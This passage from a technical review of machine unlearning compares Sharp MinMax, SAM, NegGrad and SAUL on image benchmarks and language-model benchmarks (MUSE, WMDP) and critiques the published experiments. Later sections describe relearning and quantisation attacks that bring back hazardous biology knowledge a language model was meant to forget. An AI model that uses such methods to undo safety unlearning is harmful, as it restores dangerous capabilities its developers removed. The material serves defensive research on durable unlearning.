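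The pseudocode labels its last step "sharp max", but the operations it lists are ordinary SAM steps on the reversed loss. Those would look for a flat region where the forget loss is high, which is the opposite of the stated aim. The forget optimiser may contain a correction that the pseudocode leaves out. (The equation for the forget part has a similar problem. It uses the ordinary loss, without the reversed sign, and would partly train the network to keep labelling the forget images correctly.)

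The difference affects how fast the model forgets. Moving uphill on the reversed loss makes the network more confident in the correct labels, which usually shrinks the gradient. Suppose the gradient has size 1.0 at the current weights and 0.4 at the shifted point, in the same direction. The step size is then proportional to 1.0 for plain ascent, 0.4 for SAM and 1.6 for sharpness maximisation. Sharpness maximisation may therefore forget more just because it takes larger steps.

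### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

These results all start from models trained with SGD. "SGD" means plain SGD in both parts of the network, and "SAM" means the full method with a radius of 0.1.

| Forget set | Method | Forget | Retain | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, high | NegGrad, SGD | 12.9% | 92.9% | 68.2% |
| | NegGrad, SAM | 19.0% | 98.6% | 72.8% |
| | Sharp MinMax, SGD | 20.8% | 92.3% | 67.9% |
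| | Sharp MinMax, SAM | 7.1% | 97.4% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100, medium | NegGrad, SGD | 60.3% | 93.2% | 66.2% |
| | NegGrad, SAM | 80.1% | 98.9% | 72.2% |
| | Sharp MinMax, SGD | 66.0% | 91.4% | 65.8% |
| | Sharp MinMax, SAM | 60.9% | 97.4% | 70.7% |
| ImageNet, high | NegGrad, SGD | 25.1% | 88.8% | 71.8% |
| | NegGrad, SAM | 29.9% | 91.0% | 73.7% |
| | Sharp MinMax, SGD | 29.8% | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| | Sharp MinMax, SAM | 16.7% | 88.3% | 72.5% |

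Splitting the network does not help by itself. With plain SGD, Sharp MinMax did worse than NegGrad on all three measures for each of these forget sets.

With SAM, the split brought forget accuracy on the high CIFAR-100 set to within four points of the retrained model's 3.3%, and retain and test accuracy were both higher than under NegGrad with SGD. Compared with NegGrad with SAM, retain and test accuracy each fell by about 0.1 points for every extra point of forgetting. When NegGrad used SGD instead of SAM, retain accuracy fell by 0.92 points and test accuracy by 0.76 for every extra point.

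On the medium CIFAR-100 set, Sharp MinMax with SAM and NegGrad with SGD ended less than a point apart in forget accuracy, both close to the retrained model's 57.5%. Sharp MinMax's retain accuracy was 4.3 points higher and its test accuracy 4.6 points higher, so its advantage on this set did not come from unlearning less.

The choice of random seed does not explain the improvement either. Over three seeds on ImageNet, the average ToW rose from 80.2 ± 0.1 with SGD to 87.9 ± 0.0 with ASAM. The split adds only 2% to 3% to NegGrad's running time.

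### The size of the forget part

If confining the overfitting protects the rest of the model, a larger forget part should do more damage. Tang and Khanna expected ImageNet to need a smaller forget part, because ResNet-50 has less spare capacity on ImageNet and the forget and retain sets would depend on more of the same weights.

On CIFAR-100, however, the size of the forget part hardly mattered. With ASAM and forget parts of 10%, 30% and 50% of the network, ToW on the high set was 82.7, 82.3 and 82.8. The average over the three forget sets was higher at 50% (89.6) than at 30% (87.9), though some over-forgetting on the medium set may have raised the signed score. Overfitting evidently does not have to be limited to a small part of the network for the method to work.

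The experiments did not include a random choice of weights. If a random 30% worked equally well, the benefit would come from having two separate groups of weights, not from choosing them by gradient size.

Separate weights did not clearly produce separate representations either. For models trained and unlearned with ASAM, the Wasserstein entanglement score was 52.7% after Sharp MinMax and 52.4% after NegGrad, where lower means better separation. The variance-based measure showed better separation after Sharp MinMax (23.1) than after NegGrad (26.6).

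### Where Sharp MinMax does worse

Sharp MinMax does not beat other methods in every setting, although Tang and Khanna write that it improves on them "across all settings". In their own results with SAM on the low-memorisation sets, NegGrad beat it by 94.2 to 92.5 on CIFAR-100 and by 92.8 to 90.0 on ImageNet. The retrained model still recognises nearly all of these images, so there is little to gain from forcing the network to overfit to them.

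It was not the best method on CIFAR-10 either, where the forget set was random. Starting from a model trained with large-radius ASAM and using ASAM for unlearning, it scored about 96, while SalUn scored about 98. Tang and Khanna suggest that deliberate overfitting may be too aggressive for small-scale unlearning. That is reasonable, but SalUn's score includes credit for a forget accuracy one point below the target, and without that credit the two scores would be about equal.

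Tiny-ImageNet gives clearer evidence of forgetting too much. With 10% of the weights in the forget part, ASAM lowered forget accuracy from plain SGD's 52.8% to 43.2%. The retrained model scored 59.4%, so plain SGD had already forgotten too much, and ASAM forgot even more.

On the vision transformer, the method failed in the opposite direction. With AdamW as the base optimiser, the scores were:

| Method | High | Medium | Low |
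|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad | 80.4 | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| NegGrad with ASAM | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| Sharp MinMax without ASAM | 14.8 | 42.1 | 95.2 |
| Sharp MinMax with ASAM | 76.3 | 95.6 | 103.4 |

Without ASAM, the score on the high set fell to 14.8, probably because the network had forgotten very little. The model was probably not broken, since a broken model would also score badly on the low set, where this one scored 95.2. Its scores resemble those that Zhao and colleagues found for a CIFAR-100 model with no unlearning (2.6, 51.6 and 98.3). Adding ASAM mostly fixed the low score on the high set, but Sharp MinMax still scored lower there than plain NegGrad.

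Sharp MinMax's performance also depends on the kind of uphill move. Momentum SAM, which had given NegGrad its best average on CIFAR-100, raised Sharp MinMax's average only from 76.8 to 80.1, compared with 87.9 for ASAM. On the medium set, Sharp MinMax scored 73.1 with Momentum SAM, lower than the 76.7 it scored with plain SGD.

### Other ways to separate or confine unlearning

SalUn is random labelling with a mask that confines the updates to some of the weights. On CIFAR-100, it used the same step size as ordinary random labelling, so comparing the two helps to show what a mask does without deliberate sharpening. With SGD, the mask barely changed the average ToW (75.1 without it and 74.9 with it). With ASAM, it raised the average from 77.0 to 84.6.

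In Sharp MinMax, too, a mask helps only when the optimiser is sharpness-aware. SalUn does not try to find a sharp minimum, so part of the benefit must be possible without one, but SalUn does not reproduce all of it. On the high set, ASAM raised SalUn's forget accuracy from 16.6% to 20.9%, whereas SAM lowered Sharp MinMax's from 20.8% to 7.1%.

A mask can also prevent forgetting. On the high ImageNet set, SalUn changed 30% of the weights and scored 45.0 with SGD, compared with 74.6 for ordinary random labelling, even though SalUn's step size was twice as large.

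Newer methods mostly confine unlearning to part of the network without trying to overfit. Malekmohammadi and colleagues, for example, change only some weights, which they choose using a rule inspired by SAM. Kwon and colleagues divide the weights by what the network has learned, treating the bird and its background separately. In language models, *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) uses SAM to smooth the loss landscape, whereas Sharp MinMax tries to sharpen it for the forget set.

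The forgetting and retaining objectives can also be separated in time. Cheng et al. (2026) proposed a two-phase method in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*. The first phase raises the loss on the forget set while preserving accuracy on the retain examples least related to it. The second phase repairs the damage to closely related retain examples, using a gradient projection that removes the part of an update that would undo the forgetting. They report better forgetting and better retained accuracy than existing methods. This suggests that reducing the conflict between the two objectives can help without dividing the weights or looking for a sharp minimum.

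### Separation or overfitting

Sharp MinMax's gains in retained accuracy can be explained without overfitting, because SAM seems to protect the retain set about equally well with or without the split. On the high CIFAR-100 set, replacing SGD with SAM raised retain accuracy by 5.1 points and test accuracy by 3.8 with the split. Under NegGrad, which has no split, the same change raised them by 5.6 and 4.7 points.

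The extra forgetting is harder to explain. SAM raised forget accuracy by 6 points under NegGrad but lowered it by 14 under Sharp MinMax. This could be because the forget part no longer has to compete with a retain set that SAM learns well, or because sharpness maximisation makes the forget part overfit. The published runs change the optimiser in both parts at once, leaving half of the necessary comparison empty. For the high CIFAR-100 set, the forget accuracies are:

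| | Plain ascent on the forget part | Sharpness maximisation on the forget part |
|---|---|---|
| SGD on the retain part | 20.8% | Not tested |
| SAM on the retain part | Not tested | 7.1% |

The most useful missing experiment would use SAM on the retain part and plain ascent on the forget part. If forget accuracy also ended near 7%, with similar retain and test accuracy, then separating the objectives and using SAM for the retain set would be enough to produce the result. If forget accuracy stayed near 20%, the drop to 7% would be due to how the forget part is treated.

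Even then, sharpness maximisation might help only because it takes larger steps. To check this, a researcher could increase the step size of plain ascent on the forget part until forget accuracy reached 7.1%, then compare the retain and test accuracy of the two versions. If these matched, sharpness itself would have no benefit.

To show that the network overfits, a researcher would need to test it on similar images that it has not trained on. They could train a new original model without some of the medium-memorisation images, then use Sharp MinMax to forget others with similar scores. If accuracy fell on the forgotten images but not on the held-out ones, the network would have overfitted to the forget set. A similar fall on both would mean it had lost a more general ability to recognise such images. Until someone runs this test, the results are good evidence for treating the two objectives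 separately and using SAM, but not for overfitting as the cause.

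## Whether the forgetting lasts, and what optimiser choice does in language models

A model may mislabel a photograph it was meant to forget while its weights still hold most of what it learned from that photograph. A relearning test checks for this by training the unlearned model briefly on forget data and measuring how much accuracy returns. If accuracy returns faster than a model retrained without the forget data could learn it, unlearning had only suppressed the information, not removed it.

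### Relearning on CIFAR-100

Tang and Khanna trained each unlearned model for one pass through its whole forget set, with step sizes from 0.002 to 0.004. The table shows the rise in forget accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the high-, medium- and low-memorisation sets.

| Method and unlearning optimiser | SGD-trained, step 0.002 | ASAM-trained, step 0.002 | SGD-trained, step 0.004 | ASAM-trained, step 0.004 |
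|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad, SGD | 8.6 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 14.7 |
| NegGrad, ASAM | 8.5 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| Sharp MinMax, SGD | 13.1 | 15.1 | 16.1 | 18.5 |
| Sharp MinMax, ASAM | 8.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Random labelling, SGD | 7.1 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| Random labelling, ASAM | 6.2 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.5 |

For NegGrad on SGD-trained models, SGD and ASAM recover about the same amount, with ASAM recovering slightly more at the largest step size, although Tang and Khanna conclude that SAM is consistently more resilient. SGD's extra forgetting therefore seems to last. Going by the accuracies in the main results, the smallest step size would take NegGrad from an average of about 57% to 66% with SGD, and from about 61% to just under 70% with ASAM. These figures don't show that SGD's forgetting is easier to undo, even though SGD usually ended in a sharper region, where one might expect a little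 training to undo more of it.

Relearning restores much less forget accuracy when Sharp MinMax is run with ASAM than with SGD. This is odd, because the method is supposed to leave the forget set at a sharp point. Tang and Khanna's explanation is that relearning mostly affects the sharp part of the network. That might protect retained accuracy, but it doesn't explain why forget accuracy rises less. A simpler explanation is that the steps in the pseudocode would search for a flat region of high forget loss. The ASAM version had also forgotten more before relearning, so it had more accuracy to recover.

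The training optimiser has a steadier effect. Across the three step sizes, ASAM-trained models recovered more than SGD-trained ones in 17 of 18 comparisons, and in the other the difference was 0.04 points. ASAM-trained models may retain more traces of the forget set, or they may learn any set of images faster.

Comparison with a retrained model would help to separate these explanations. A retrained model would also gain accuracy from a pass through the forget set, as it learned those images for the first time. Tang and Khanna don't report that gain, so the 8.6-point rise can't all be attributed to hidden memory. The average also includes the low-memorisation set, where forget accuracy was already near 100% and could hardly rise. A better test would train both the unlearned and the retrained model on half of the forget images and measure their accuracy on the other half.

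### Measuring what a language model has forgotten

A passage of text has no single correct label, so researchers measure what a language model can still recall. On MUSE, a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles, verbatim recall measures how closely the model reproduces a passage, and knowledge recall measures how well it answers questions about the text. A second knowledge score covers related text that the model should still remember.

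Most of these studies treat lower recall of the forget set as better, but zero is not what retraining gives. On the Books test, Choi and colleagues list these scores:

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge recall | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

A retrained model can still guess some answers and continue some sentences plausibly. An unlearned model that scores zero on both has over-forgotten.

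### Quantisation and simpler optimisers

Developers often quantise a language model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its group. Quantisation can bring back text that the model had apparently forgotten, even though it isn't intended as an attack.

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, asked whether the optimiser used for unlearning affects how much of the forgotten material returns. They ranked optimisers by how much information each uses about the loss. Sophia uses the gradient and estimates of curvature, Adam uses the gradient, 8-bit Adam uses a compressed gradient, and 1-bit Adam uses only the sign of each gradient entry. They ran all four with negative preference optimisation (NPO) on MUSE. The forgetting looked similar at first, but once the models were quantised to 4 bits, it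 held up worst with Sophia, somewhat better with Adam, and better still with the compressed versions of Adam.

These are the fuller results for NPO on the Books test, before and after quantisation:

| Unlearning optimiser | Verbatim recall | Knowledge recall | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 → 48.5 | 0 → 34.8 | 53.7 → 51.0 |
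| 1-bit Adam | 0 → 30.7 | 0 → 25.8 | 35.9 → 52.5 |
| Sign-only SGD | 0 → 15.6 | 0 → 20.6 | 44.5 → 42.0 |
| SAM | 0 → 30.0 | 0 → 22.5 | 35.2 → 46.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 → 16.2 | 23.9 → 16.4 | 36.6 → 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 54.8 → 38.5 |

Quantising the Adam-unlearned model brought back nearly all the knowledge that the quantised original had (34.8 against 36.8). 1-bit Adam kept more of the forgetting, but it had also done more damage before quantisation, with retained knowledge 18 points lower than Adam's. The News test is a fairer comparison, because there the two optimisers started almost level on all three scores:

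| Unlearning optimiser, News | Verbatim recall | Knowledge recall | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.4 → 34.2 | 64.0 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Adam | 0.9 → 34.0 | 48.2 → 50.0 | 43.4 → 47.0 |
| 1-bit Adam | 0.7 → 14.4 | 45.6 → 35.3 | 42.3 → 41.4 |
| Hybrid | 8.9 → 8.4 | 35.9 → 32.0 | 38.9 → 34.0 |

After quantisation, the model unlearned with Adam reproduced the news articles as well as it had before unlearning. With 1-bit Adam, verbatim recall was 20 points lower, but the model also lost about 6 points of retained knowledge.

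Lang and colleagues suggest that a compressed gradient acts as a "denoiser", mapping slightly different weights onto the same values. But their update rule compresses the gradient, not the weights, so this is at best an analogy. How far each weight moves may matter more. Suppose quantisation rounds to the nearest 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. If it moves the weight to 0.58, the new value rounds to 0.6 and the change survives. 1-bit Adam moves every weight by the full step size, while ordinary Adam takes smaller steps where the gradients disagree from batch to batch. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a larger step size makes unlearning more robust to quantisation.

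### Zeroth-order and hybrid unlearning

A zeroth-order optimiser never computes a gradient. It moves the weights x a short distance μ in a random direction u, measures the loss there, and then does the same in the opposite direction. The difference gives an estimate of the slope, which the optimiser averages over q random directions:

(1/q) Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x − μuᵢ)) / 2μ] uᵢ

If μ is 0.01 and the loss is 2.03 on one side and 1.97 on the other, the estimated slope in that direction is 0.06/0.02, or 3. On average, this estimate points along the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the mean loss over random nearby points. Minimising the smoothed loss favours weights whose loss stays low after a small random change. SAM is similar, but it minimises the highest loss nearby instead of the average.

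The estimate is noisy, which worsens the zeroth-order results. Before quantisation, the model still recalled some of the books, and its retained knowledge was 17 points below the Adam-unlearned model's. After quantisation, it recalled less than the Adam-unlearned model, but its retained knowledge had fallen to 21.1. With gradient difference instead of NPO, retained knowledge fell to 11.0. Much of the low recall therefore came from the model getting worse at answering questions of any kind, as happened with SCRUB on images.

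The hybrid optimiser alternates between 20 steps of Adam and 20 zeroth-order steps on Books (50 of each on News), always ending with the zeroth-order steps. Changing the interval on Books to 5 or 100 steps made little difference to how well the forgetting lasted. The forgetting was less durable when Adam took more steps than the zeroth-order optimiser, and slightly weaker when Adam took fewer.

On Books, the hybrid matched Adam on all three scores before quantisation, and quantisation restored none of the text the hybrid had forgotten. The hybrid's retained knowledge dropped by 16 points, but so did the original model's. Adam avoided that drop, probably because quantisation also undid some of the damage from unlearning. The hybrid did worse than 1-bit Adam with gradient difference on News, where verbatim recall rose to 19.0 under the hybrid and 11.8 under 1-bit Adam.

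The settings also favoured the hybrid. Lang and colleagues searched step sizes up to five times as large for the zeroth-order and hybrid optimisers as for Adam. On Books, those optimisers ran for up to 1,000 steps, while Adam made one pass through the data. If larger weight changes survive rounding better, part of the hybrid's advantage could come from these settings. Tuning Adam over the same range would show how much.

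Lang and colleagues also tested relearning by training the unlearned models for 100 steps on part of the forget set. The zeroth-order model recalled less afterwards than models unlearned with Adam, sign-only SGD or 1-bit Adam. Sign-only SGD and 1-bit Adam were only occasionally better than Adam. To see why, they mixed the weights of pairs of unlearned models in varying proportions. Scores stayed about the same across mixtures of the Adam and 1-bit models, so those two were in the same low-loss region, but scores varied across mixtures of the Adam and zeroth-order models, so zeroth-order unlearning had found a different region. Simplifying the optimiser therefore seems to help against quantisation and relearning for different reasons.

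### SAM against relearning

*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* applies SAM to the forget loss alone, treating the uphill move as a stand-in for the attacker:

minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is a small change an attacker might make to them, and L_forget is low when the model has forgotten. For small ρ, the inner maximum is roughly L_forget(θ) + ρ‖∇L_forget(θ)‖. The method therefore penalises a steep slope around the unlearned model, because a steep slope would let a few relearning steps undo much of the forgetting.

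The main test used WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored about 64%. The attack fine-tuned each unlearned model on a few texts from the forget set. The last three columns give WMDP accuracy after attacks of different strengths. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Unlearning method | MMLU | WMDP, unlearned | 20 texts, 1 pass | 20 texts, 3 passes | 60 texts, 1 pass |
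|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

(RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget texts.)

Without SAM, three passes over 20 texts restored essentially all of the lost accuracy. SAM made NPO and gradient difference much more resistant to this relearning, with little loss of general knowledge. It did little for RMU, which changes only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Adding more forget texts weakened SAM's protection faster than making more passes over the same texts.

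The benefit was smaller on MUSE. After relearning, verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books was 67.5 with NPO alone and 58.4 with SAM added. For the news articles, it was 56.6 and 51.5, not far from the original model's 58.3. SAM's radius also has to be chosen carefully. At a tenth of the chosen value, verbatim recall of the books was slightly higher than with plain NPO, and at ten times that value, retained knowledge fell from 35.5 to 23.9.

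A rise in WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning on 20 texts is better evidence that knowledge survived unlearning than the CIFAR-100 figures are, because a model can hardly learn the answers to most of the questions from so few texts. The same study fine-tuned on news stories, maths problems and film reviews. These teach no biology, so any hazardous knowledge that comes back must still have been in the weights. NPO with SAM also kept more of its forgetting in these tests.

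### Setting how much forgetting is enough

NegGrad, NPO and most other methods keep pushing the model to forget until the run ends. SAUL, the method of Choi and colleagues, turns the target into a constraint: minimise the retain loss, provided that the forget loss is at least some threshold τ. A multiplier λ controls how hard the method pushes, and each step updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(τ − forget loss))

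where μ sets how fast λ changes. Suppose τ is 10, μ is 0.1 and λ is 0.5. If the forget loss is 6, λ rises to 0.9. If the loss then jumps to 20, the formula gives −0.1, so λ becomes zero and SAUL trains only on the retain set until the forget loss drops below the threshold again.

SAUL also uses SAM for both the retain and forget sets. For the forget set, it shifts the weights to the nearby point where the loss on that set is lowest and requires the loss to reach τ even there. Choi and colleagues caution that this alone does not imply that the model resists recovery attacks.

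They compared methods at roughly equal forgetting, which avoids the main weakness of the SGD and SAM comparison on images. On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, they removed 1% of the data from a small Llama model and tuned the methods until almost nothing of the removed answers remained. They combined accuracy on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts into one utility score. The original model scored 81.9, SAUL 72.8 and Sharp MinMax, without its weight mask, 62.6. Adding the stopping rule raised Sharp MinMax to 67.1 and NPO with SAM from 55.2 to 57.6.

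The versions of SAUL with parts removed are more informative, because they fill in all four combinations:

| | Constant pressure to forget | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient on the forget set | 61.2 | 66.0 |
| SAM on the forget set | 57.3 | 72.8 |

SAM lowered utility when the method kept unlearning and raised it when the method stopped in time. The listed settings suggest that all four versions used SAM on the retain set. Most of the difference came from questions about real authors, the knowledge closest to what the model was forgetting. Sharpness-aware forgetting can therefore cause excess damage or protect against it, depending on how long it runs.

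The comparison with Sharp MinMax is harder to interpret because the two methods probably also differ in base optimiser. SAUL used AdamW, while Sharp MinMax's step size of 0.03 lies in the range that Choi and colleagues searched for SGD. On WMDP, where all methods ended near 25%, the gap almost closed, with MMLU accuracy at 54.2% for SAUL and 53.5% for Sharp MinMax.

The threshold at which the constraint stops the forgetting also has to be chosen, and on MUSE Books it was set too high. Choi and colleagues aim to forget "no more than necessary", but SAUL reduced knowledge recall to 0.8, far below the retrained model's 28.9. Retained knowledge was 48.3, compared with 74.5 after retraining.

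### The training optimiser in language models

These language-model studies all change the unlearning optimiser or objective and keep the original training unchanged. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which compares AdamW with versions based on Muon, does the same. None tests the CIFAR-100 finding that a SAM-trained model forgets less than an SGD-trained one.

They also say little about plain SGD, because language-model researchers usually unlearn with Adam or AdamW. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) does test SGD, and found that one pass of unlearning with AdamW raised the forget loss more than five passes with SGD, with a better retain loss. The paper attributes this to AdamW's use of earlier updates, which lets its steps grow when successive gradients point in similar directions. The claim that SGD forgets more comes from comparisons with SAM and need not hold against other optimisers.

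The closest work on the training optimiser is *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which pretrained language models of 20 to 150 million parameters with AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned them on new data. At equal performance on the new task, the SAM-trained models had lost less of what they learned in pretraining. This resembles the CIFAR-100 result, but the forgetting here is a side effect of learning something else. A model that resists it might still forget particular passages when an unlearning objective targets them directly.

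No study found by December 2026 trains a language model with different optimisers and then unlearns from each, so the image result appears to be untested in language models. Testing it would not require pretraining, because the original MUSE models learned the books and news articles during fine-tuning. A researcher could repeat only that stage with SGD, SAM and AdamW until all three models recalled the text equally well. To see whether the training optimiser matters, the researcher could then unlearn the text from each model with the same optimiser and compare how much they still recall when they have kept the same amount of other knowledge. A fourth model, fine-tuned without the forget text, would show the level of recall at which unlearning should stop and how much a relearning test can teach a model that never learned the text.
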